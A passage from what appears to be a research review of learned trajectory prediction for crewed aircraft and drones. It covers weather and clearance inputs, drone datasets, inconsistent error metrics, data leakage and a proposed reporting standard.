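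For some aircraft types, the Kalman filter was more accurate than the particle filter. It did better on climbs by the Boeing 787-10, which had only 61 training climbs, and on descents by two turboprops, the Dash 8 and the Pilatus PC-12. Turboprops often descend at a fixed rate, as the Kalman filter assumes.

### Adding weather and flight details

Weather forecasts and flight details are available before a climb begins. In *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas tested whether this information improves predictions for ten aircraft types climbing above about 15,000 feet. They used UK Met Office forecasts and 60 days of UK traffic between May 2019 and April 2020. As in the descent study, a learned model supplied some of BADA's inputs, here thrust and calibrated airspeed.

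They kept 14 inputs. Six describe the weather:

- the average wind along the aircraft's track
- the rate at which that wind changes
- the rate at which the overall wind strength changes
- the average difference between the forecast temperature and the standard atmosphere
- the variation in that difference
- the rate at which that difference changes

The other eight are the airline, the departure airport, the point where the flight leaves London's airspace, the type of flight (domestic, European or long-haul), the month, the lowest and highest altitudes of the climb, and the difference between the two. Time of day, day of the week and crosswind were left out because they added too little.

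In a test on the 737-800, the wind along the track and the airline were by far the most useful inputs for predicting airspeed. For thrust, the highest altitude was the most useful, followed by the destination and route. These two were more useful than the weather, probably because they indicate how much fuel the aircraft carries, and so its mass.

The study compared two ways of using the inputs, a Gaussian process and a deep ensemble. A Gaussian process bases its forecast on similar past flights, and the forecast is less certain when there are few such flights. The deep ensemble averaged the forecasts of eight neural networks trained from different starting points. The baseline model also used BADA but ignored all 14 inputs. Gaussian processes were 22.5% better than the baseline and deep ensembles 20% better, averaged over the ten aircraft types and six measures of accuracy. The gain was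 about 25% for climb time and climb rate, but only about 10% for airspeed.

Deep ensembles did better for the three aircraft types with more than about 20,000 climbs (the 737-800, A320 and A319), while Gaussian processes did better more often for rarer types. One exception was a business jet with only 371 climbs, for which the deep ensemble was better on all six measures.

These gains do not show how much the weather contributes, because the final comparison added all 14 inputs at once. A live system might also gain less, because the researchers calculated the weather inputs along the path the aircraft actually flew. A live system would first need a rough forecast of that path. It would also need to know the highest altitude of the climb in advance, which depends on the controller's clearance.

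### The value of flight intent

Clearances can give a predictor information about a manoeuvre before it begins. *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction to optimize automation* tests how much this helps. Its model turns a transcript of the controller's instruction into a list of numbers and adds it to FlightBERT++, which outputs all future positions at once. The data came from nine days of Chinese air traffic in February 2021. The table gives the study's mean errors without and with the instruction.

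| Forecast length | Position error (NM), without | With | Altitude error (feet), without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.16 | 0.15 | 33 | 28 |
| 1 minute | 0.33 | 0.29 | 162 | 112 |
| 3 minutes | 1.03 | 0.77 | 453 | 246 |
| 5 minutes | 1.55 | 1.22 | 570 | 320 |

Adding the instruction makes little difference to predictions over 20 seconds, partly because some crews have not yet acted on it. Over five minutes, it reduces the position error by 21% and the altitude error by 44%. Altitude probably benefits more because the instruction often gives the exact level. In one example, a controller cleared an aircraft to 10,400 metres. Without the instruction, FlightBERT++ predicted that the aircraft would climb but level off at about 10,100 metres, almost 1,000 feet too low. The test concentrated on manoeuvres that followed an instruction, so the average gain over all traffic would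 be smaller.

In the earlier *Aircraft trajectory prediction with enriched intent using encoder-decoder architecture*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) also improved longer forecasts, reducing the error ten minutes ahead from 4.9 to 3.4 nautical miles. They attribute the gain to both better intent data and the model's design, so intent data alone may help less.

Some of the crew's intent is available without speech recognition, since Mode S can transmit the altitude selected on the autopilot. Jarry, Dalmau and colleagues (2025) show in *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* how much error remains even when a model is given every such setting. They used onboard recordings from Airbus A320s, which include an estimate of the aircraft's mass. Their model combines known equations of motion with neural networks that estimate how the aircraft's speed and climb angle change.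 They simulated 500 complete flights with this model and with a BADA-based program, and gave both programs the altitudes, speeds and climb rates that the crews had selected throughout each flight.

| Phase | Learned model, mean altitude error (feet) | BADA-based program (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 305 | 704 |
| Level flight | 29 | 40 |
| Descent | 597 | 1,838 |

Even when all future settings were known, the learned model's average error in descent was more than half the usual vertical separation minimum. However, errors could build up over the whole flight, whereas a live system could correct them at each radar return. Jarry and colleagues also caution that the comparison favours their model, because it was trained on the same airline's A320s, while BADA describes the aircraft type in general.

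At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their intentions to each other by radio. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) uses these calls to predict where an aircraft is heading. A language model first identifies the speaker from a list of possible aircraft, or answers "Unknown".

Besides radio transcripts, Petit and colleagues propose giving FlowATC wind forecasts, published routes and flight plans, but they have not tested this yet.

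### When extra inputs make forecasts worse

A model trained on few flights can fit patterns that are only coincidences. In the weather study, which had only 461 PC-12 climbs, the 14 inputs made airspeed forecasts for that aircraft 5% to 13% worse, depending on the method and the measure. If most of one operator's few climbs took place on windy days, a model could not reliably separate the operator's effect from the wind's. The same inputs improved the PC-12's climb-time forecasts by 16% to 24%, so it may be best to choose inputs separately for each quantity and aircraft type.

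Some inputs can also make a model less accurate outside its training area. Schimpf and colleagues trained networks on flight plans, and the networks learned corrections for familiar routes but did much worse on a new one. Using the airline and departure airport as inputs carries a similar risk, because their effects may change when an airline changes its procedures.

A prediction that relies on a clearance can be wrong if the crew mishears it. For example, a controller might clear an aircraft to level off 1,000 feet below another, but the crew keeps climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. The forecast shows the two aircraft as separated, yet the climbing one reaches the other's altitude 30 seconds after passing its cleared level. *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction to optimize automation* suggests comparing the flown path with the predicted one to catch such mistakes.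 This comparison works only after the aircraft has begun to deviate. A second forecast that ignores the clearance could warn earlier, but it would bring back the nuisance alerts that cleared altitudes help to avoid.

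## How accurate are learned predictions for uncrewed aircraft?

Learned predictions for small drones are typically off by between less than a metre and almost 30 metres, but the main published tests cover only predictions up to about six seconds ahead. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres in five seconds, so an error of 6 metres is more than a tenth of the distance flown. Large remotely piloted aeroplanes fly much like crewed ones, and most of the research concerns small drones.

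### Why small drones are hard to predict

A small drone can change direction far faster than an airliner. At a bank angle of 25 degrees, an airliner flying at 450 knots takes about 160 seconds to reverse course, in a turn more than 12 nautical miles wide. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with the same bank angle takes 7 seconds, in a turn 44 metres wide. A drone with several rotors can also stop and fly backwards without turning.

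Wind also affects predictions for drones more than for airliners. If a headwind is 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) stronger than expected, any aircraft that holds its airspeed will be 300 metres behind its predicted position after a minute. That is about 2% of the distance an airliner covers in that time, but a third of the distance covered by a drone flying at 15 metres per second. Some drones hold their speed over the ground instead, which removes this error until the wind is too strong for the motors, though gusts still push them sideways.

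A drone's path depends on its mission. A survey drone flies parallel lines and turns around at the end of each, an inspection drone hovers and then moves to the next part of the structure, and a delivery drone flies fairly straight before descending. Drones have few shared routes like those that models learn from near airports, and a pattern learned from one operator's missions may not apply to another's.

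### What the drone shares

A cooperative drone provides information about itself, such as its position or mission plan. With the plan, a predictor can account for a turn before it begins, and the remaining error comes mainly from wind, timing and changes to the plan. With only the position, the predictor has to infer the next manoeuvre from the path so far. A non-cooperative drone provides no information, so a radar, camera or other sensor has to detect it first, and the sensor's measurement error carries over into the forecast.

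A drone can move from one group to another during a flight. Xiang and Chen distinguish drones inside the traffic management network from those that drop out of it, for example when they lose communication. A system that relies on shared plans therefore also needs a way to predict drones' paths without them.

The studies below cover both drones that share their position and drones that share nothing. None gives the predictor a mission plan, so they do not show how accurate a forecast could be with one.

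### Predicting from reported positions

In an early study, *Recurrent LSTM-based UAV Trajectory Prediction with ADS-B Information*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on 67 flights and tested it on seven. The network used the last 16 position reports to predict the next two. Reports came two to three seconds apart, so the forecasts reached four to six seconds ahead. With each new report, the software retrained the network on the flight so far, which let it adapt to that drone.

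In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the most accurate of five networks had an average error of 6.25 metres, compared with 14.96 metres for the next best. Its error rose when a drone changed direction. The researchers did not test a constant-velocity baseline, so the benefit of learning is unknown.

The printed error formula also divides the squared errors in latitude and longitude by the number of metres in a degree, when it should multiply to convert degrees to metres. If the error was calculated this way, the horizontal part would shrink to almost nothing, and the 6.25 metres would be nearly all altitude error. The formula may just be misprinted.

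Zhou and Shi (2024) tried to identify the manoeuvre before predicting the path in *Design of UAV flight state recognition and trajectory prediction system*. Their classifier used position, speed, acceleration and other onboard measurements to sort flight into climb, level flight, turning, circling and descent. They then used a separate predictor for each mode.

The classifier was least reliable when the aircraft was changing direction. It recognised 94% of climbing samples in the test data, but only 82% of turning samples and 79% of circling samples. A wrong classification selects the wrong predictor, so the method is weakest in the manoeuvres where a straight-line forecast also fails. Zhou and Shi found that recognising the mode reduced prediction error, but they did not report how far ahead they were predicting. Their recording contained 10,000 readings taken a tenth of a second apart,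 or about 17 minutes of flight.

Researchers still use recurrent networks to predict drone trajectories, for example in *VECTOR* (2024) and *A Lightweight LSTM Model for Flight Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous UAVs* (2025).

In *Diffusion-based 4D Trajectory Prediction and Distributed Control for UAV Swarms*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) predicted the paths of drones flying in formation. They recorded about 7,900 frames of three drones in city, factory, laboratory and rural settings. Their model first makes a rough forecast along each axis separately. A diffusion model then estimates the forces this forecast leaves out, such as wind and downwash from neighbouring drones.

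The model used eight frames to predict the next 12. Its final error was 0.27 metres, compared with 0.58 metres for a Kalman filter and 0.33 metres for the best competing network. However, Li and colleagues do not state the time between frames, and the result means little without it. The drones flew at about 4 metres per second on average. At 20 frames per second, the rate of the data in one of their control tests, 12 frames would last 0.6 seconds and the error would be 11% of the distance flown. At 2.5 frames per second, which is common in pedestrian research, the 12 frames would last 4.8 seconds and the error would be 1.4% of the distance.

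The three drones always flew in preset formations, which makes their movements more regular than those of unrelated drones. When Li and colleagues tested the model on CityNav, a public dataset without synchronised formation flights, its final error was 1.44 metres, against 2.08 metres for the Kalman filter. That is 31% lower than the filter's error, compared with 53% lower on the formation flights. The model also failed in some sharply curved parts of the formation flights, where the drones affected each other most.

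### Predicting simulated drones

Simulation can supply many more examples. For *UAV-MM3D*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated seven types of drone in virtual towns in clear weather, rain, fog and snow. Their model combines the last second of the drone's path with camera images, which show how the drone is tilted. The table gives its final error in metres.

| Look-ahead time | Kalman filter | LSTM | Model with images |
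|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.85 | 4.97 | 4.32 |
| 3 seconds | 33.50 | 17.78 | 17.29 |
| 5 seconds | 58.96 | 27.84 | 26.94 |

The model with images more than halved the Kalman filter's error at five seconds, but the filter performed suspiciously badly. Its error after one second was 9.85 metres. If it had started with the right velocity, the drone would have needed to accelerate at about twice gravity to produce an error that large. The error grew almost in proportion to time, as if the filter's velocity estimate were wrong by 10 to 12 metres per second, when the simulated drones had top speeds of only 5 to 27 metres per second. Poor settings or noisy input could explain this, and a better-tuned filter might have removed much of the apparent benefit of learning. Compared with the LSTM, adding images reduced the five-second error by only 3%.

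The simulated flights are also unlike most real missions. In clips of about 20 seconds, the drones fly flattened ovals with random changes in height and speed. A model can learn to continue an oval without learning how drones fly deliveries or inspections. The weather settings change the light, rain and fog that affect the sensors, but Zou and colleagues do not describe any wind.

### Predicting drones that broadcast nothing

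Even the current position of a non-cooperative drone is uncertain. In *Efficient UAV trajectory prediction*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined radar with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Despite the paper's title, their network estimates the drone's current position, not its future one. They trained it on three types of drone and tested it on a fourth, the DJI M300. Its position error was 1.67 metres, compared with 2.79 metres for an earlier method that used only lidar.

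The speed error matters more for a forecast. Smoothing the track and correcting outliers reduced it from 5.26 to 1.38 metres per second. If the forecast assumes constant velocity, this reduces the error added after five seconds from about 26 metres to about 7. The corrections use some later measurements, so a live system would have to wait briefly for them.

In *Label-Free Long-Horizon 3D UAV Trajectory Prediction*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) predicted real flights from camera images alone, using MMAUD, a public dataset of drones filmed from the ground. They trained one version of their model on positions measured by a precise laser tracker and the other on positions that software extracted automatically from lidar and radar, which would be much cheaper to collect. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres. Its last column shows the best competing method at five seconds.

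| Conditions and training | Now | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | Best competitor, 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, laser tracker | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 3.85 | 6.29 |
| Day, automatic positions | 1.95 | 2.77 | 4.21 | 6.20 | 6.29 |
| Night | 3.25 | 4.28 | 7.34 | 15.04 | 10.79 |

Liang and colleagues report an error reduction of around 40% at five seconds without manual labels, but in their results only the version trained on laser-tracker positions achieves this. The version trained on automatic positions improved on the best competitor by about 1%, although that competitor used laser-tracker data and sound as well as images. At night, a method that used only microphones was more accurate after five seconds, because darkness does not affect sound.

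The competing methods estimated the current position and then extrapolated in a straight line, so the comparison does not separate improvements in detection from improvements in prediction. All the flights took place around rooftops and car parks. The model did worse when a drone flew close to the ground, behind trees, or more than about 100 metres away, where it appeared as only a few pixels.

### When a model learns the dataset's habits

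Some of a drone predictor's apparent accuracy can come from how researchers recorded the flights. Nyblom, Ovrén and Gustafsson (2026) examined this in *Residual Kalman Dynamics for Event-Based UAV Forecasting*, using FRED, a dataset of seven hours of drone flights. Its recordings come partly from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures at fixed intervals.

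The researchers carefully tuned a constant-velocity Kalman filter, then trained models to correct its forecasts. The table gives the final error in pixels, which cannot be converted to metres without knowing the drone's distance from the camera.

| Forecast | 0.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned Kalman filter | 37.3 | 94.7 |
| Linear correction from current position and velocity | 34.3 | 81.9 |
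| Network with recent track | 28.1 | 68.1 |
| Network with recent track and event-camera image | 24.7 | 62.5 |

The best network reduced the filter's error by about a third, but at 0.8 seconds more than four fifths of this gain could be achieved without any image. Drones near the edge of the picture tended to turn back towards the middle, and fast drones tended to slow down. A simple formula using only velocity and position in the picture explained about a quarter of the variation in future acceleration. Pilots probably turned back to keep the drone in view, a reason that would not apply on a real mission.

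Nyblom and colleagues then removed half the training samples so that position and velocity no longer predicted acceleration in the rest. On the normal test set, the network without images had a 19% higher error when predicting 0.8 seconds ahead than it did after training on a random half. With event-camera images, the increase was 8% to 9%. The images therefore gave the model some information about the drone's actual movement, but part of the original accuracy depended on patterns specific to the dataset.

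*Event-Only Drone Trajectory Forecasting with RPM-Modulated Kalman Filtering* (Nyblom and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset without machine learning. Its method estimates propeller speed from the event camera and gives the filter's constant-velocity assumption less weight when the propellers spin fast. This improved only slightly on a standard Kalman filter, and straight-line extrapolation was almost as good.

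### Are drones easier to predict than airliners?

A drone forecast that is wrong by 6 metres is not necessarily better than an airliner forecast that is wrong by a kilometre, because the drone has flown only a short distance and its speed limits how large the error can be. After five seconds, a drone that never exceeds 10 metres per second is at most 100 metres from its constant-velocity forecast, even if it immediately flies the other way.

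Five seconds into the same 25-degree banked turn, the airliner is about 57 metres from its straight-line forecast and the drone about 49 metres. The error is 5% of the distance flown for the airliner but 99% for the drone.

The table converts the errors from several tests to a share of distance flown. The shares are rough because they rely on assumed speeds where the studies do not report them.

| Test | Look-ahead time | Error | Speed used | Share of distance |
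|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners over Switzerland | 60 s | 220 m | 450 knots, assumed | 1.6% |
| Mixed traffic near San Francisco | 128 s | 2,157 m | 240 knots, assumed | 14% |
| Drone position reports, 2022 | about 4 s on average | 6.25 m | 15 m/s, assumed | 11% |
| Simulated drones, 2025 | 5 s | 26.94 m | 17 m/s, mean of top speeds | 31% |
| Drones filmed by day, automatic positions | 5 s | 6.20 m | 10 m/s, assumed | 12% |

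For the simulated drones, the error would be an even larger share of the distance flown if they flew below their top speeds. If every drone had been the fastest type and flown at top speed, the error would still be 20% of that distance.

A drone can also turn much further than an airliner in the same look-ahead time. In five seconds, the drone in the example can complete about 70% of a course reversal, while the airliner needs almost two minutes to turn as far. A five-second drone forecast is therefore closer in difficulty to a two-minute airliner forecast than to a five-second one. At these look-ahead times, the drone errors are 11% to 31% of the distance flown, compared with 14% near San Francisco. The small drone errors in metres therefore do not show that drones are easier to predict. The percentages do not prove that drones are harder to predict either, because the traffic, sensors and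 models all differ.

Measuring error as a share of distance flown does not work for a hovering drone, because it covers no distance and even a 10-centimetre error would be an infinite share. In *Trajectory modelling and execution for multi-Unmanned Aerial Vehicle applications*, Huang notes that drone prediction research has no agreed set of performance indicators and covers only some applications. The studies above, for example, report no separate results for routine delivery or inspection flights.

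### What public drone data exist

Most public drone datasets were built to find drones in images, not to predict where they will fly. Zou and colleagues list several of them, and the table also includes FRED and the formation flights that Li and colleagues recorded.

| Dataset | Size | Main sensors | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-UAV-RGBT | about 297,000 frames | Colour and infrared cameras | Real |
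| Anti-UAV410 | 150,000 frames | Infrared camera | Real |
| M3D | 83,999 frames | Camera, radar, lidar | Real and simulated |
| MMAUD | about 50,000 frames | Camera, microphones, radar, lidar | Real |
| MAV6D | 33,489 frames | Colour camera | Real, indoors |
| FRED | 7 hours | Colour and event cameras | Real |
| Three-drone formations | about 7,900 frames | Onboard positioning | Real |
| UAV-MM3D | 400,000 frames | Cameras, radar, lidar | Simulated |

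Frame counts make these datasets look larger than they are. At 15 frames per second, a 20-second flight produces 300 nearly identical frames. Zou and colleagues report a total of 400,000 frames for UAV-MM3D, but their detailed count is about 341,000 frames in 1,100 clips, or roughly six hours of flight. Gao and colleagues put MMAUD at just over 1,700 seconds, or about 28 minutes. By comparison, the Swedish dataset for crewed aircraft covers almost 170,000 flights.

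Many of the camera datasets mark the drone's position only in the image, so researchers cannot use them directly to measure errors in metres. MMAUD has precise three-dimensional positions from a laser tracker, but its flights stay within about 100 metres of the sensors.

The descriptions of these datasets list neither mission plans nor wind measurements. The formation data come closest to recording flight intent, with labels for each drone's intended speed change (speed up, slow down or hold) and which of eight sectors it is heading towards. To measure how much a shared plan improves a forecast, researchers would need the plan, the wind and the flown path for the same flights, over minutes instead of seconds and from more than one operator.

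## Why are published error figures so hard to compare?

Published error figures are hard to compare because researchers test on different flights, give their models different amounts of information, and measure errors in different ways. Even on one public dataset, the same model has a final error of 0.49 km in one test and 0.26 km in another.

### Different measures, units and data

The 46 studies reviewed in *The Evolution and Taxonomy of Deep Learning Models for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* differ widely in the error measures they report. Of these, 28 report the mean absolute error (MAE) and 27 the root-mean-square error (RMSE), but only nine report the average displacement error and eight the final displacement error.

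Mean error and root-mean-square error (RMSE) can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one predictor is always 1 km off, while another is exactly right three times out of four and 3 km off the fourth time. The second has the lower mean error, 0.75 km, but the first has the lower RMSE, 1 km compared with 1.5 km. Researchers also average different things. If a forecast is 3 km too far north and 4 km too far east, the aircraft is 5 km from its predicted position, but the mean absolute error (MAE) over the two coordinates is 3.5 km.

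Many results in the review have no unit. For example, NRAT, a transformer designed to cope with noisy input, has an RMSE of 0.015 and an MAE of 0.011. A network that sorts flights into clusters before predicting their paths has the same figures. However, the two models used data from different Chinese sources, and 0.015 could stand for a very different distance in each case.

| If 0.015 is in | It means |
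|---|---|
| Kilometres | 15 m |
| Degrees of latitude | 1.7 km (0.9 NM) |
| A 0-to-1 scale covering 5 degrees of latitude | 8.3 km (4.5 NM) |

The largest of these is over 500 times the smallest, so the matching figures say nothing about which model is more accurate.

Published errors can be hard to compare even when they have units. The review gives average displacement errors of 0.0082 km for DA-STGCN and 0.009 km for ST-GAT, both graph networks. But DA-STGCN was tested on recorded traffic near airports, while ST-GAT predicted fighters in a combat simulator, and elsewhere the review gives ST-GAT's error as 0.098 km. DA-STGCN's 8.2 metres is also doubtful, because near San Francisco the constant-velocity baseline was already 56 metres off after three seconds. The review's text gives the 0.0082 without a unit, so it may be in degrees, which would make the error about 900 metres.

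The review excluded drones because they operate so differently from commercial aircraft, but it included several studies of simulated air combat, even though a fighter evading an opponent surely operates no more like an airliner than a delivery drone does.

Limited access to data also makes error figures hard to compare. The OpenSky archive is free, but some of the commercial platforms charge for their full data. The review counts twelve studies that used these platforms but lists 16. It has another twelve entries for data from aviation authorities and other institutions in China, the United States and Europe, many of which restrict access. So other researchers often cannot test a competing model on the same flights.

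The review still concludes that hybrid models, which combine several kinds of network, have the lowest errors, at about 0.011 to 0.012 km. Its tables give no unit for several of the hybrid results close to those values, and the review says direct numerical comparison is difficult. Its ranking of model types therefore has little support.

### One public dataset, three tests

A public benchmark should solve much of this, because everyone can use the same flights. *Predicting Like A Pilot* (Patrikar, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called TrajAir, the airport data behind the ASCENT results mentioned earlier. It covers 111 days of traffic at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, which has one runway and no control tower. An ADS-B receiver at the airport collected the tracks, including radar positions that a ground service rebroadcasts for aircraft without ADS-B.

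Patrikar and colleagues removed points above 6,000 feet or more than 5 km from one end of the runway, and interpolated the rest to one position per second. In their test, a model is given 11 seconds of flight and predicts the next 120. It may predict five paths, and only the one closest to the actual path is scored. Across four separate weeks of the data, their own model, TrajAirNet, had a final error of 1.41 to 1.72 km, compared with 4.08 to 4.31 km for constant velocity.

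Later researchers changed the test, so when Prutsch and colleagues evaluated ASCENT in March 2026, they had to use three set-ups to compare it with earlier models. The table gives final errors at two minutes.

| History | Paths | Data | Best earlier model (km) | ASCENT (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 5 | Average of four weeks | 1.55 (TrajAirNet) | 0.58 |
| 16 s | 5 | Average of four weeks | 0.88 (CoATP) | 0.59 |
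| 40 s | 20 | All 111 days | 0.39 (GooDFlight) | 0.26 |
| 11 s | 5 | All 111 days | None listed | 0.49 |

In the same set-up, ASCENT's error is a third lower than GooDFlight's, at 0.26 km against 0.39 km. ASCENT's error in a different set-up is 0.49 km, which makes it look less accurate than GooDFlight if the two figures are compared directly. ASCENT's error fell from 0.49 to 0.26 km because it had a longer history and 15 more attempts at a close prediction. Since both changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

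A smaller difference is that the 11-second set-up scores one position every ten seconds, while the 16-second set-up scores one every five. If the error grows steadily with time, the same forecast has an average error over 120 seconds about 4% lower when scored every five seconds than when scored every ten, because the average includes more early positions.

The length of the history may also change which flights are in the test. An aircraft apparently has to stay within the recorded area for a whole sequence, which lasts 131 seconds with 11 seconds of history and 160 seconds with 40. The area is 10 km across, so an aircraft flying straight through the middle stays long enough only if it is slower than about 148 knots in the first case and about 121 knots in the second. A light aircraft that flies straight out from the runway end at 90 knots leaves the area after 108 seconds, too soon to be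 included in either test.

TrajAir therefore contains an unusually large share of aircraft that are turning, mostly as they fly the airport's rectangular circuit, which helps explain why the constant-velocity baseline has such large errors. At 90 knots an aircraft flies about 5.6 km in two minutes, and the baseline's final error is about three quarters of that distance.

### Baselines that change between papers

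Published errors for the same simple method can differ widely between comparisons. Nearest neighbour, for example, finds the most similar track in the training data and uses what that aircraft did next as the forecast. On the first of the four weeks, its average error is 3.13 km in the 11-second comparison and 0.86 km in the 16-second one. Five more seconds of history can hardly explain this difference, since the constant-velocity error barely changed (1.79 and 1.68 km). The two sets of figures come from different research teams, who probably programmed the search differently.

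Some figures may also have been copied from one set-up to another. In the comparison with 40 seconds of history and 20 paths, nearest neighbour has a final error of 2.70 km and a graph network called STG-CNN has 2.35 km. Patrikar and colleagues had reported the same two values for the first week, with 11 seconds of history and five paths. If the values were copied, the older methods were tested with less history and fewer paths than the newer ones.

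### Testing beyond the training area

Prutsch and colleagues also tested ASCENT on TartanAviation, a later dataset that adds 222 days of recordings from the same airport and includes aircraft more than 5 km away. They split the files into two parts, with the first and last quarters in one and the middle half in the other. The table gives the final error on the first part, with 11 seconds of history and five paths.

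| Training data | Tracks in the test | Final error (km) |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAir | All | 1.25 |
| TrajAir | Only those within TrajAir's range | 0.58 |
| Other part of TartanAviation | All | 0.60 |

A model trained on tracks like the distant ones had an error of only 0.60 km on the full test, so those tracks are not much harder to predict. The model trained on TrajAir had an error of 1.25 km because its training data included no aircraft that far out. Five kilometres is 2.7 nautical miles, less than the separation minimum around most airports with radar control, so a filter that looks like routine data cleaning can determine whether a model is useful for separating aircraft.

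Prutsch and colleagues also never tested a model at an airport other than the one it was trained on. TartanAviation includes a second airport, which has a tower, but they trained and tested on its data separately.

### When test data leak into training

Leakage means that a model has seen some of the test data, or something very close to it, during training. This makes its errors look smaller than they would be on new flights.

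Overlapping windows are the most obvious cause. Suppose researchers take a ten-minute flight with one position per second and cut it into 470 windows of 131 seconds, each starting one second after the last. If they put a random 20% of the windows in the test set, a typical test window has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. That neighbour shares 130 of its 131 positions with the test window.

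A model could then score almost perfectly by matching a window to its neighbour and repeating the path that followed. The window that starts one second earlier would contain 119 of the 120 future positions, and the model could estimate the last by continuing in a straight line.

Nearest neighbour does this, so it is an easy way to check for leakage. Its final errors on TrajAir's four weeks were between 1.7 and 2.7 km. If the same method is accurate to within a few metres, researchers should check how they divided the data.

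Keeping every window from one flight in the same set removes the overlap, but other kinds of leakage remain:

- Two flights by the same aircraft on the same day may share a pilot, a route and the wind.
- If a model takes in several aircraft at once, one aircraft's test window can contain another aircraft's training track. Assigning each aircraft to one set does not prevent this, so researchers have to divide the data by time.
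- Researchers may try many designs and report the one with the lowest error on the data they used to choose it. Prutsch and colleagues describe training and validation sets for TrajAir but no third set for a final test.
- Two datasets can share recordings. TartanAviation includes TrajAir's, and Prutsch and colleagues do not say whether they removed the shared days before training on one and testing on the other. The 0.58 km in the table above may therefore be too low.

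Splitting training and test data by time can noticeably change a model's measured error. When Silvestre and colleagues tested their Madrid arrival-time model on flights from the month after the training period, its error an hour before landing was 24% higher. Part of that increase may reflect a real change in traffic between the months, but that change would affect a live system too.

### What controlled comparisons have found

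To tell whether one design is better than another, researchers have to change one thing at a time. *Neural Networks for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* (Ayala Hernández, Ayala and colleagues, 2023) does this for ten questions that earlier work had not answered, using several dozen variants of the same set-up.

Some more complex networks did worse than simple ones, and extra input features could make predictions less accurate. In the more challenging scenarios, training a model for specific trajectories helped, and the length of the known track also affected accuracy. Accuracy fell steeply as the models predicted further ahead.

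Ayala Hernández and colleagues found that differential features, which describe how a value changes from one point to the next, were crucial for good performance, yet most studies did not mention them. Two papers could therefore describe the same network and get very different errors because of a step that neither reported.

These results are from 2023 and predate the flow-matching models described earlier, so they do not show that simple networks would still perform best. Later work does support the point about data preparation. In one of ASCENT's controlled tests, a CVAE decoder had a final error of 1.33 km when given only aircraft-centred coordinates. Adding the aircraft's absolute position reduced this to 0.80 km, and then replacing the decoder with ASCENT's learned mode queries reduced it to 0.60 km. The added input reduced the error more than the new decoder did, at least when the changes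 were made in that order.

Patrikar and colleagues' results also show how little one can tell about a model's accuracy from knowing that it is a transformer. A standard transformer had a slightly larger final error than a constant-velocity model on two of the four weeks (4.36 km compared with 4.30 km, and 4.19 km compared with 4.16 km). ASCENT, which is also a transformer, had less than a seventh of the standard transformer's error on those weeks.

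### Scoring more than accuracy

Some newer tests try to measure whether a forecast is usable as well as accurate. One such protocol, *FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, September 2026), tests general-purpose language models instead of networks trained on trajectories. It uses 708 recorded flight segments from two types of light aircraft. The models predict the aircraft's state one second ahead, or over the next three steps, and return 45 values in a fixed format.

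Each model gets five scores, for format, valid values, physical consistency, safety and accuracy. The safety score depends on errors in airspeed, altitude and vertical speed. For example, an altitude error below 1 foot earns full marks and an error of 10 feet or more earns none.

In the one-second test, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-3-Pro had similar accuracy scores, 91.8% and 92.6%, but safety scores of 64.5% and 92.7%. Wu and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that accuracy and safety are separate abilities, but a simpler explanation may be that the two scores measure the same errors on very different scales. The accuracy score divides each error by the full range of the quantity, and the protocol's range for altitude runs from −1,000 to 60,000 feet. If the accuracy score uses that range, a 10-foot error is 0.016% of it and barely lowers the score, while the same error reduces the safety score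 for altitude to zero.

The gap also depends on the task. Over three steps, the two models' safety scores are 73.3% and 75.2%. Grok-4 had the highest safety score of all 21 fully tested models in the one-second test, but the third lowest over three steps.

None of this measures the separation between aircraft. Ten feet is less than the 25-foot steps in which the more precise transponders report altitude, and a hundredth of the usual 1,000-foot vertical minimum. The safety score leaves out horizontal position and the distance to other aircraft, so a forecast could place the aircraft a mile to one side and still receive the maximum score. Wu and colleagues themselves warn against using the overall score to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

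The format check is worth copying, however. One language model, QVQ-72B-Preview, gave a usable answer in only 2.7% of cases, so its average error gives almost no information about the other 97.3%. The average error of a trajectory model can be misleading in the same way if researchers leave out flights with data gaps, holding patterns or unusual manoeuvres. A live system has to predict those flights too, or at least alert the controller when it cannot.

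### What a fair test would report

A minimum reporting standard would let readers judge whether two error figures are comparable. The table lists what the standard should require and shows how well ASCENT's 0.49 km result on TrajAir meets it. ASCENT is a good test case because its paper is more thorough than most.

| What to report | ASCENT on TrajAir |
|---|---|
| Dates, area, altitudes and filters | 111 days at one airport, below 6,000 feet and within 5 km of one runway end |
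| Number of flights and aircraft, as well as windows | Not reported |
| How flights and days were divided between training and test | Follows TrajAir's official division |
| Results on later dates and at a new airport | Other dates at the same airport, possibly with shared days |
| History, look-ahead time and time between positions | 11 s, 120 s, and one predicted position every 10 s |
| Horizontal error in metres or nautical miles, and vertical error in feet | One combined three-dimensional error |
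| Error of the most probable path, next to any best-of-K error | Only the closest of five paths |
| Median and largest errors, as well as the mean | Only the mean |
| Constant velocity and a well-tuned simple network on the same windows | Constant velocity, and older networks with 11 s of history on the four weeks only |
| Separate results for straight flight, turns, climbs and descents | Not reported |
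| Variation between repeated training runs | Not reported |
| Share of cases without a usable forecast | Not reported |

Most of the missing entries could be filled in without new data. ASCENT already assigns a probability to each path, so the error of its most probable path could be calculated from the existing forecasts, as could the vertical error and the largest errors. Repeated training runs would take more computing time, and a test at a new airport would need a suitable set of recordings.

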